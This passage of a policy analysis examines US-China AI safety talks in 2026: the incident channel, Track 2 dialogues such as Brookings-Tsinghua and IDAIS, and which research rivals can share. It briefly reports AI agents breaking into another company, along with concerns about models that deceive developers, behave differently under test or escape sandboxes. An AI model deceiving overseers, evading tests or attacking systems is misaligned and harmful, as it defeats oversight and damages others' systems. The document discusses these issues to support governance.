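The presidents had many other subjects to cover, including Taiwan, trade, drugs and online fraud. They could agree in a minute that humans should stay in control, but comparing methods of testing models would take engineers several days, and there is no public sign that engineers from the two governments have begun. Trump's interest in the subject is also uncertain. In September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reported that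 in Shenzhen he again warned that regulation could hamper innovation.

### A security dialogue run by the Treasury

Finance and trade officials have led the 2026 AI talks. Bessent leads for the United States, and his main counterpart has been He Lifeng, with whom he also negotiates tariffs. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry announced that the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI as part of the eighth round of economic and trade consultations. The Chinese foreign ministry, which had led at Geneva, was now referring journalists' questions elsewhere.

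The two countries' armed forces hold their own talks and met separately in November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) noted in its headline that military talks were continuing alongside trade talks. The September talks on AI did not cover chip export controls.

National security shapes some parts of the arrangement more than others. The incident channel has a security framing because it exists to warn of dangers to national security, but the participants are economic officials. Military AI was apparently not an announced subject in September, but by November Bessent was describing an agreement about it. As treasury secretary, he had no authority over the armed forces that would have to follow it.

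Using the Treasury has practical advantages. Bessent and He already met regularly and had recently reached agreements, so both governments had a working channel. Leaving out chips also avoided the subject over which the Geneva talks had gone badly. But finance ministries and trade negotiators do not test AI models or command armed forces, so other departments would have to carry out much of what they agree. In the United States, the obvious body for testing is CAISI, but it also has instructions to assess "adversary" systems, so Chinese engineers might be wary of telling it how they test their own.

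### Do military topics make talks a hostage?

People who want to keep military AI out of safety talks often argue that including it would make the talks more vulnerable to the wider rivalry. When relations worsen, a government that wants to show anger cancels a meeting, and a meeting with the other side's armed forces is an obvious one to cancel.

China did this in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. It cancelled calls between regional commanders, annual talks on defence policy, and meetings on military safety at sea. The maritime meetings are the most worrying precedent for AI talks, because officers used them to discuss dangerous encounters between ships and aircraft, and China cancelled them just when such encounters were becoming more likely.

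But on the same day China suspended five kinds of civilian cooperation: talks on climate change and joint work on illegal drugs, transnational crime, legal assistance and the return of illegal migrants. Since China suspended even the climate talks, which dealt with a clear shared danger, it might also have suspended a purely civilian AI dialogue.

Not all civilian channels recovered faster than the military ones. Biden and Xi agreed to resume climate talks in November 2022, about three months after China suspended them. They agreed to restore military channels and cooperation on drugs only when they met in California a year later. Officers did not meet again to discuss safety at sea until April 2024.

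The suspension limited contact between the two countries' defence ministers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Lloyd Austin, the US secretary of defence, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. China declined, saying that the Americans had not created the right atmosphere. The two ministers would not have been talking if an AI agent had broken into a military network that week.

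The two governments seem to disagree about what such channels are for. American officials tend to see them as a safety measure that is most useful when relations are worst. Chinese officials have compared them to a seat belt that encourages a driver to speed. On this view, a state that feels provoked should not make it safer for the other side to keep provoking it. American and Soviet naval officers continued their annual safety reviews during the dispute over Afghanistan, but only because both governments wanted to. In 2022, China did not want to continue its talks with the United States.

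In July 2024, China also suspended talks on arms control and nuclear proliferation, which civilian diplomats had led, because of American arms sales to Taiwan. Yet four months later, in Lima, Xi agreed to the sentence on nuclear weapons. The presidents could evidently settle a narrow military point even after China had stopped the regular talks in which officials might have prepared it.

The 2026 talks have continued despite some smaller disputes. Shortly before Shenzhen, the United States and nine other countries signed a declaration on AI, and a journalist asked Mao Ning whether this would affect the leaders' meeting. According to the Shanghai business news service Yicai, she criticised closed and exclusive groups in AI but said the two sides were still in contact about the meeting. Bessent told CNBC that the presidents did not discuss spying allegations involving Jensen Huang, who had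 recently left as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia.

These were mild tests, since both leaders wanted the summits to succeed and neither dispute was about Taiwan. In Shenzhen, shortly before calling for cooperation on AI, Xi warned that the United States must "do the right thing" on Taiwan to avoid a major setback in relations. If there is another crisis over the island, China could suspend the AI dialogue whether or not weapons are on its agenda. A quarrel over tariffs could now interrupt the dialogue too, because China treats it as part of the trade consultations.

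The record therefore supports only a modest form of the hostage argument. China cuts military channels early and can be slow to restore them, so a forum that depends on defence officials risks being suspended. Excluding military subjects reduces that risk a little, but it can't protect a forum from a government that is prepared to suspend even climate talks.

### Why a narrow military danger can be easy to agree on

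Some people draw the opposite conclusion from the same talks, arguing that one well-chosen military danger can be the easiest place for rivals to begin. In 2024, a broad discussion of AI risk at Geneva produced nothing in writing, but six months later the two presidents reached an agreement on a military subject, nuclear weapons. Experts outside official channels had done some of the groundwork.

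Concern about relative gains helps to explain why. A nuclear war started by a machine's mistake would ruin both countries, and promising to prevent one gives neither much advantage over the other. Lonergan similarly argues that the 2026 dialogue and incident channel would not restrain AI innovation or change the balance of AI power between the two countries.

It also helps that Xi and Biden could make such a promise without describing a warhead, a computer network or a model. The exchange on testing that Bessent hoped for would cover a civilian subject, but it could reveal what the testers know about weapons. A military topic can therefore be less sensitive than a civilian one.

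However, the two leaders took a year longer to agree on the nuclear sentence than the South China Morning Post had expected when it anticipated something like it in November 2023. Before the Geneva meeting, American officials had also publicly urged China and Russia to make such a commitment. If this was the easiest subject on the list, the harder ones may take a very long time.

Agreement is easy when each side can picture the harm, would suffer from it, and gives up little by saying it should be prevented. This is true of the nuclear sentence and of the misuse of AI, which both governments have also endorsed preventing. The danger does not have to be military, since criminals who use AI to attack banks are a police matter in either country. Autonomous drones are as military as nuclear weapons, but both armed forces want them, and the promise about them that the newspaper expected in 2023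 never came.

The Shenzhen understanding fits this pattern. A rule for all major military operations covers much more than a rule for nuclear launches, because armed forces already use AI in planning conventional war and expect it to give them an advantage. China published the narrow rule in 2024 but not the wider one in 2026. We would expect this difference if agreement becomes harder as the rule begins to affect weapons both sides value. However, this is only one comparison, and the two American administrations also announce agreements differently.

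Bessent told CNBC that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition", Reuters reported. In the same interview, he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. Trump had said in September that "whoever wins AI wins." Lonergan cites this remark alongside the Chinese government's five-year plan, which gives AI a central place and sets a goal of scientific and technological leadership. Both governments are trying to win the AI race, and so far they have agreed only on steps that don't slow their own progress.

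### What the agreements leave undefined

Even the subject of the 2026 agreements is unclear. The White House uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI, while most researchers use "superintelligence" for a future system that far exceeds human abilities. A Chinese officer could therefore accept a rule about super intelligence and conclude that it doesn't apply to the targeting software in use today. Americans can likewise misread Chinese terms. In Shenzhen, Xi wanted to guard against *ānquán* risks, which could mean accidents, foreign attacks or both. Lonergan adds that China judges AI partly by its effect on the security of the regime and the party, a concern that American negotiators will not share.

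"Involved" is no clearer, because it describes both an officer who studies the evidence for each target and one who approves 300 targets in an hour without reading the files. The second officer gives little protection against a faulty system. To make the rule useful, the two governments would have to say how much time and information the person needs, and whether they can realistically refuse.

Neither side could check the other's compliance. Lonergan notes that the September agreements have no enforcement or verification mechanism. An inspector visiting a command centre could see people at their desks but not how much they influenced decisions, and engineers could change that influence later with a software update. The Cold War rules for ships at sea needed no inspectors because both crews could see a violation.

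The incident channel needs no inspectors, so it may be the most useful thing the two governments have agreed on. Its value depends on details that neither government has published. Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to qualify or what each side would have to report. EconoTimes added that officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. By contrast, the American-Soviet agreement of 1971 listed the events that required a message.

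In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, another American company, and investigators needed six days to piece together how the agents had come to attack it. The United States and China would still have to decide whether such an event calls for an immediate alert, because the agents might go on to attack something in China, or for an alert only if they do. They would also have to decide how soon the company must tell its own government, since a hotline to Beijing is of little use if the US government learns of the accident from the news.

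A government that receives an alert must decide whether to believe it. Suppose Chinese officials find foreign AI agents in a ministry's network and put the chance of an accident at 20%. The United States then sends an alert that a company has lost control of its agents. Assume that the United States would always report a real accident, but would also send a false alert as cover after one in four deliberate attacks. Out of 100 break-ins, 20 would be accidents, all with true alerts, and 80 would be attacks, 20 of them with false alerts. Half the alerts would be true, so the officials should raise their estimate to 50%, which may not be enough to stop them from retaliating.

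If they thought the Americans would lie after only one attack in 20, there would be 20 honest alerts and 4 false ones, and the estimate would rise to 83%. The same message would then be far more reassuring. A government can earn that trust by sending alerts about small incidents that the other side can check for itself, which favors a low threshold and frequent alerts. But each alert also reveals weaknesses in the sender's systems to a rival, so a government that worries about relative gains will want a high threshold.

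## Unofficial dialogues and joint research between Western and Chinese experts

American and Chinese officials have discussed AI only a handful of times. Experts from the two countries have been talking for longer and in more detail, though they can't commit their governments to anything. Two of their dialogues took opposite approaches to military AI. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing made it the subject of their dialogue in 2019. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which began in 2023, instead bring scientists together to discuss loss of control and catastrophic misuse.

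### A dialogue about military AI

The participants in the Brookings and Tsinghua dialogue come mainly from foreign policy and defence. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs, led the Chinese side through Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy. John Allen, a retired Marine general who was then president of Brookings, led the American side in the early years. Later American participants include Colin Kahl, who headed policy at the Pentagon under President Biden. They knew how officials and officers would react to an idea, though none of them spoke for a government.

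The dialogue has produced, among other things, a set of shared definitions of AI terms. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) discusses two definitions of an autonomous weapon that show why this work is useful. The American definition is close to the description that most states accept at the weapons talks: a weapon that selects and engages targets without further human action. Critics complain that this could include a naval mine. Another influential definition, which resembles China's position at the talks, covers only systems that expand their own abilities beyond human expectations. A drone that hunts for targets by itself but never learns anything new is autonomous under the American definition but not under the other. If the two governments promised to restrict "autonomous weapons"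 without agreeing on a definition, each could keep the promise as it understood it and still accuse the other of breaking it.

The participants have also worked through scenarios, which can show where a rule would fail in practice. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a suitable scenario, in which an armed AI system patrolling a border mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire. Experts from both countries could ask what each government would know in the first hour and whether it would believe the other's explanation.

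In September 2026, the month Xi visited the White House, Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* set out an American and a Chinese perspective on which uses of AI in national security are acceptable and what steps the two countries could take. Separate perspectives commit the writers to less than a joint text would, and let each writer be frank about what their own side would refuse.

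Participants make modest claims for the dialogue. In mid-2026 Ryan Hass of Brookings discussed it in Geneva with David Edelman, a former White House technology official. According to Brookings' *From Geneva*, they drew on seven years of experience to discuss why continued talks matter during strategic competition. The dialogue has lasted beyond China's suspension of military contacts in 2022. Hass and Edelman also discussed cyberattacks and biological threats that AI makes easier, which both countries fear. Groups without an army could pose either threat, and IDAIS took up both at about the same time.

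### Scientists on loss of control and misuse

Four computer scientists convened the first IDAIS meeting: Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, organises the series. At each meeting, participants agree on a statement and sign it.

| Meeting | Main danger discussed | Main proposals |
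|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, England, October 2023 | Uncontrolled development of advanced AI | Developers should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Catastrophic and existential risks | "Red lines" that no AI system should cross |
| Venice, September 2024 | Loss of control and malicious use | Emergency agreements, proof of safety from developers, research on verification |
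| Shanghai, July 2025 | AI systems that deceive their developers | Red lines that others can verify, and an international body to coordinate this |
| London, 2026 | Cyber and biological attacks by non-state actors | Protection of critical infrastructure, stronger safeguards, better testing |

The spending figure comes from *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024), which collects passages from joint statements. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* summarises the first four meetings and lists the signatories. Most of them work at universities, research institutes and AI companies, including Anthropic and China's Zhipu AI. No armed force or defence ministry is among the listed employers. However, Fu Ying, one of the founders of the military dialogue, signed the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai statements. She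 evidently felt able to work on both subjects but saw a need to discuss them separately.

IDAIS's summaries do not mention how armed forces use AI, but some of the proposals would affect them. In Beijing, the scientists wanted to prohibit systems that can copy or improve themselves without human help, seek power, deceive their creators, help to build weapons of mass destruction, or conduct cyberattacks. The summary makes no exception for armed forces, many of which want AI systems that can conduct cyberattacks.

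The proposed enforcement would hardly reach those forces, though. In the Venice statement, reproduced in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, the scientists wanted developers to show domestic authorities that their systems would not cross the red lines. One way they proposed to enforce global standards was to deny market access to companies that broke them. This could work against a company that sells its models abroad, but hardly against a defence ministry that builds a system only for its own use.

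By 2026 the scientists were themselves using national-security language. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports their warning that non-state actors with little technical skill would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, creating unprecedented risks to critical infrastructure and national security. The signatories called on states to recognise a common threat. A footnote in Tsinghua's Chinese version defines non-state actors as those acting without government authorisation, whether for ideology, money or some other motive. This definition includes criminal gangs but excludes hackers working for an intelligence service. The scientists could therefore ask every government to help prevent attacks without accusing any of them of carrying them out.

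Even this agenda comes close to weapons, since Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* includes cheap drones that could find and strike targets by themselves, which armies are also developing. A forum can discuss how to keep such drones from terrorists without discussing what soldiers may do with them, but both discussions would involve the same navigation software.

### Which safety research can rivals share?

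Scientists who want to go beyond statements and do research together need to know which subjects are safe. Bucknall and colleagues turned their concerns about joint research, described earlier, into a test for individual research areas. They asked whether working with a rival on an area could advance AI in general, help the rival in particular, expose secrets about another strategic technology, or give a partner an opportunity to do harm.

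They distinguish general progress from help to a rival because a leading country may tolerate an advance that everyone gets but not one that narrows its lead. This is the problem of relative gains, applied to laboratories. They then apply the distinction to four areas.

| Research area | What makes it suitable | What could go wrong | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | They confirm claims about a system without improving it | Inspectors learn about chips and security; a partner hides a way to cheat | Less challenging |
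| Shared protocols | They write down what all sides already know | Governments or companies shape the rules to suit themselves | Less challenging |
| Shared infrastructure | Some testing software is already public | Partners use shared computers to build dangerous systems | More challenging |
| Evaluations | Measuring a model does not directly improve it | Test methods reveal sensitive knowledge or bring out hidden abilities | More challenging |

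**Verification** means checking that a statement about an AI system is true. For example, suppose a government declares how many specialised chips it has and promises not to use them for a forbidden kind of training, but secretly breaks the promise on 5% of them. If inspectors examine 60 of the declared chips at random and can always recognise forbidden use, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one offending chip (1 − 0.95^60). They could do this without learning how to build a better model, but they would miss any forbidden work on undeclared chips.

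This example shows why Bucknall and colleagues thought verification suitable for rivals. The two sides can limit the inspection to a claim they both already know about. The Open Skies Treaty set a similar limit by allowing countries to fly over one another's territory only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. A government is also more likely to trust a method its own engineers helped design. But those engineers might hide a flaw that lets their country fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the methods in public and paying outsiders to find such flaws.

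Protocols are agreed procedures, such as how a company should assess a new model or protect the files that contain it. Rivals can write them without access to each other's systems. They could start by agreeing on what counts as an AI incident and who should receive which information about it. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported that experts saw room for cooperation on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity, despite mistrust and accusations of AI theft. The two governments have since announced a channel for AI incidents but have not published a definition of an incident, so officials now need this work.

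The drawback of protocols is that governments compete to write them, because a protocol that many countries adopt can give an advantage to the companies that already follow it. Bucknall and colleagues say that Chinese companies have benefited in this way from some international telecommunications standards, but regard such misuse of the process as an exception.

**Evaluations** ranked lower because a good test often includes methods for getting the most out of a model. Models did much better on many tasks when researchers told them to "think step by step", and developers later built the instruction into some products. A test of a dangerous ability can also give someone a target for building a system with that ability. Testing whether a model invents facts is much less risky. **Infrastructure** also varies in risk, from harmless software for recording test results to large clusters of computers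 that a partner could misuse.

The choice of topic within an area may therefore matter more than the choice of area. Rivals could probably share a test for invented facts more safely than a verification device that requires detailed knowledge of each other's chips, even though verification ranks higher as an area. Bucknall and colleagues also did not measure how much good cooperation would do in each area, so governments could follow their advice, share only what is easy to share, and still do little to reduce the risk of a catastrophe.

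Verification is an exception, because it could be very valuable for military agreements. A method for checking how a country uses its chips would work the same way whether a company or an army owned them. American and Soviet scientists did comparable work when they measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. Civilian researchers who improve verification are therefore helping with agreements on military AI, even if they never discuss weapons.

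### Where the two countries already have similar concerns

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) started from each country's existing concerns about AI. They read 44 government and company documents in the original languages, 30 from China and 14 from the United States, and extracted 430 passages on particular risks or ways of governing AI. They then graded how far the two countries agreed on each risk or approach.

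They found strong agreement on unreliable systems and on telling users how a system works. They found moderate agreement on dangerous capabilities, bias, weak cybersecurity and systems that nobody can interpret, and only weak agreement on privacy. Despite the moderate agreement on dangerous capabilities, the two countries approached them differently. American policy focused on how much a model would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, beyond what they could already do with the internet. A Chinese state-linked institute tested for hazardous chemicals as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. A model might pass a test for forbidden words and still give someone useful advice about making a weapon.

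From these results Siddiqui and colleagues derived a division of labour:

- Governments should discuss tests for capabilities that affect national security, and how to keep them from non-state actors.
- Engineers should negotiate standards for reliability and testing, limited to matters unrelated to national security.
- Track 2 groups should explore newer ideas, such as registering powerful models or using AI to make other AI systems safer.

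Like Bucknall and colleagues, Siddiqui's team favours shared standards for scientists and engineers and treats tests for weapons-related abilities as difficult. Siddiqui's team had no separate category for verification, probably because they studied policies written for domestic readers, who have little use for a way to check on a foreign government.

The agreement between the studies is weaker evidence than it looks. Saad Siddiqui was a lead author of both and works for the Safe AI Forum, which organises IDAIS. Bengio and Robert Trager, who signed IDAIS statements, are among Bucknall's co-authors. People who run dialogues are likely to look for things to talk about. The document study is also dated. Siddiqui's team collected its material in April 2024, and 161 of the 189 American passages came from the executive branch, above all from a Biden order that President Trump later cancelled. The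 team warns that common ground on a topic doesn't show that a dialogue about it would be worthwhile.

### Can scientists leave weapons to others?

The practical argument for keeping scientists to shared technical problems is that they already trust each other's work on them. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers write more papers together than researchers from any other two countries. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the main foreign source of co-authors for American papers on AI safety, and it kept that place through 2022, the last full year of data. Most American safety papers still have no foreign author, so there is room for more collaboration.

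Participants' expertise matters as much as trust. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that Matt Sheehan argued at a Brookings event in October 2026 that technical exchanges could improve safety without either country accepting binding limits. He wanted experts to compare ways of testing models that behave differently once they recognise a test, and of building isolated environments that such models can't escape. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said arms control was not a suitable framework at this stage because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the necessary data. A few dozen computer scientists could make progress on Sheehan's list in a week, but they would have little to add on when a commander should trust targeting software, since most of them have never seen such software.

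In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) reply that researchers who ignore weapons will lose the open science they are trying to protect. They argue that as armies come to depend on AI, ordinary advances in robotics and computer vision gain military value, so governments that fear helping a rival restrict publications, visas and foreign partnerships. These restrictions go further than necessary because governments can't tell which advances matter. The United States has already refused visas to some Chinese researchers and blacklisted several Chinese universities for work on AI weapons.

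They add that such restrictions don't work. The American V-BAT drone, which can fly in a swarm, needs only a small chip that performs 100 trillion operations a second, while American export controls at the time began at 4,800 trillion. Controls on advanced chips would not keep a country from building a similar drone. Restrictions on people can even help the rival. The United States deported the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen to China in 1955, where he founded its missile programme. Simmons-Edler and colleagues would protect military data and trained weapon systems but leave basic research open.

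This puts Simmons-Edler and colleagues at odds with some leaders of the scientific dialogues. They criticise Bengio, among others, for proposals that would restrict AI research. People who fear an AI system escaping control see limits on publishing dangerous methods as a safety measure, but Simmons-Edler and colleagues see a risk of censorship that would damage international cooperation without restricting the weapons. The two sides disagree about openness as well as about weapons. A forum that avoids military topics may still recommend the kind of restriction that military competition encourages.

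In their 2025 paper, Simmons-Edler and colleagues are mainly concerned that AI often fails in unfamiliar surroundings. A targeting system trained in forests, for instance, may misidentify vehicles in a desert. Officers may not discover this before a war, but AI researchers could help because they know how to test for it. The paper proposes a voluntary international group to set standards for such tests, with each government testing its own weapons. Governments could then share a method without revealing how their systems performed.

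That proposal closely resembles the shared protocols that Bucknall and colleagues considered suitable for rivals. Both would have experts write down how to test AI systems while keeping the systems themselves private. The two differ over whether the experts should write a procedure specifically for weapons. Such a procedure would require some knowledge of how armies fight, and a government might reasonably worry that a rival could use a good test to improve its own targeting.

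Defenders of a purely technical forum can answer that a military agenda might cause the restrictions it is meant to prevent. Universities already ask researchers to check whether foreign partners have military links. A Chinese scientist who attended a workshop on targeting software might find it harder to get another American visa, and an American who attended might face questions from an employer. These risks would keep away many of the people best able to discuss loss of control.

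Simmons-Edler's side also has a good answer, that the restrictions are arriving anyway. Governments limited visas and chips even though scientists kept weapons off their agenda. The recent secrecy about code-breaking began with research at commercial companies. The scientists' own field is also less civilian than their agenda. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic employee, signed both the Venice and the Shanghai statements, and American forces reportedly used the company's Claude model in the war with Iran. Another signatory of the Shanghai statement advised Scale AI, which has demonstrated a language model for military command and targeting.

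The evidence supports Simmons-Edler's account of the problem better than the proposed solution. Military value leads governments to restrict research, but neither paper gives a case in which researchers regained their freedom to publish or travel by joining a debate about weapons. The 2025 paper is more convincing on technical quality. It observes that AI experts are underrepresented in Track 2 dialogues and at REAIM. A few more of them could join without turning every scientific meeting into a discussion of weapons.

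### Have unofficial talks changed official policy?

Unofficial talks are supposed to prepare for official ones, and the timing is sometimes consistent with this. Experts in the Brookings and Tsinghua dialogue had been discussing limits on military AI for five years when Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. But the US government had its own reasons to want this. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that the 2022 US defence strategy already required a human in the loop for any nuclear launch. China's reasons for agreeing are less clear, and the public record does not show whether anyone from the dialogue helped persuade Xi.

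After the Beijing meeting in 2024, IDAIS scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to IDAIS. They met senior officials again after the Shanghai meeting in 2025. A year later, Xi mentioned the risk of losing control of AI in a speech at Shanghai's World AI Conference. Contributors to DigiChina's *Forum* knew of no earlier mention by him, and doubted that he meant what safety researchers mean by it. The day before the speech, the party's leading theoretical journal published an essay that suggested a broader concern with preserving human judgement and power in an age of AI. The scientists may have spread the phrase without conveying what they meant by it.

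Their influence on the official talks about non-state actors is harder to establish. Scott Bessent spoke in May 2026 of keeping powerful models from such actors, before Tsinghua announced the London Declaration on 3 June. The declaration can't have been the source of that American policy, though the scientists may have raised the subject privately.

The clearest result so far is a set of shared technical priorities. Six of the eight planning committee members for the *Singapore Consensus* (2025), an international research agenda on AI safety, had signed or would soon sign an IDAIS statement. The agenda includes loss of control, verification and monitoring, all of which IDAIS participants had discussed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) keeps all three and has a section on secure infrastructure for testing. The dialogues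 have thus influenced what scientists plan to study, which is easier than influencing a government.

Older dialogues have left better evidence, partly because researchers later gained access to Soviet sources. From 1957, the Pugwash conferences brought American and Soviet scientists together to discuss nuclear weapons directly. Some of the Americans argued that missile defences would speed up the arms race. Soviet leaders rejected this at first but accepted limits on missile defence in a 1972 treaty. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista concluded that such contacts had helped change Soviet policy. Pugwash shows that scientists can usefully discuss weapons with a rival. However, many of its members had worked on nuclear weapons or advised their governments about them, and few AI safety researchers know military AI that well.

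Unofficial experts, particularly in China, also depend on official permission more than their independence suggests. At the October event, Kyle Chan of Brookings said that having an official dialogue with Beijing's approval, even a limited one, "matters a lot". China Daily also reported that the Chinese foreign ministry had confirmed both the new AI dialogue and the incident channel, which Xinhua's account of the White House meeting had left out. Chan suggested that the two sides begin by sharing limited information about worrying incidents, some of it already public. Experts outside government could prepare such exchanges now, since discussing an incident already in the news requires no secret information.
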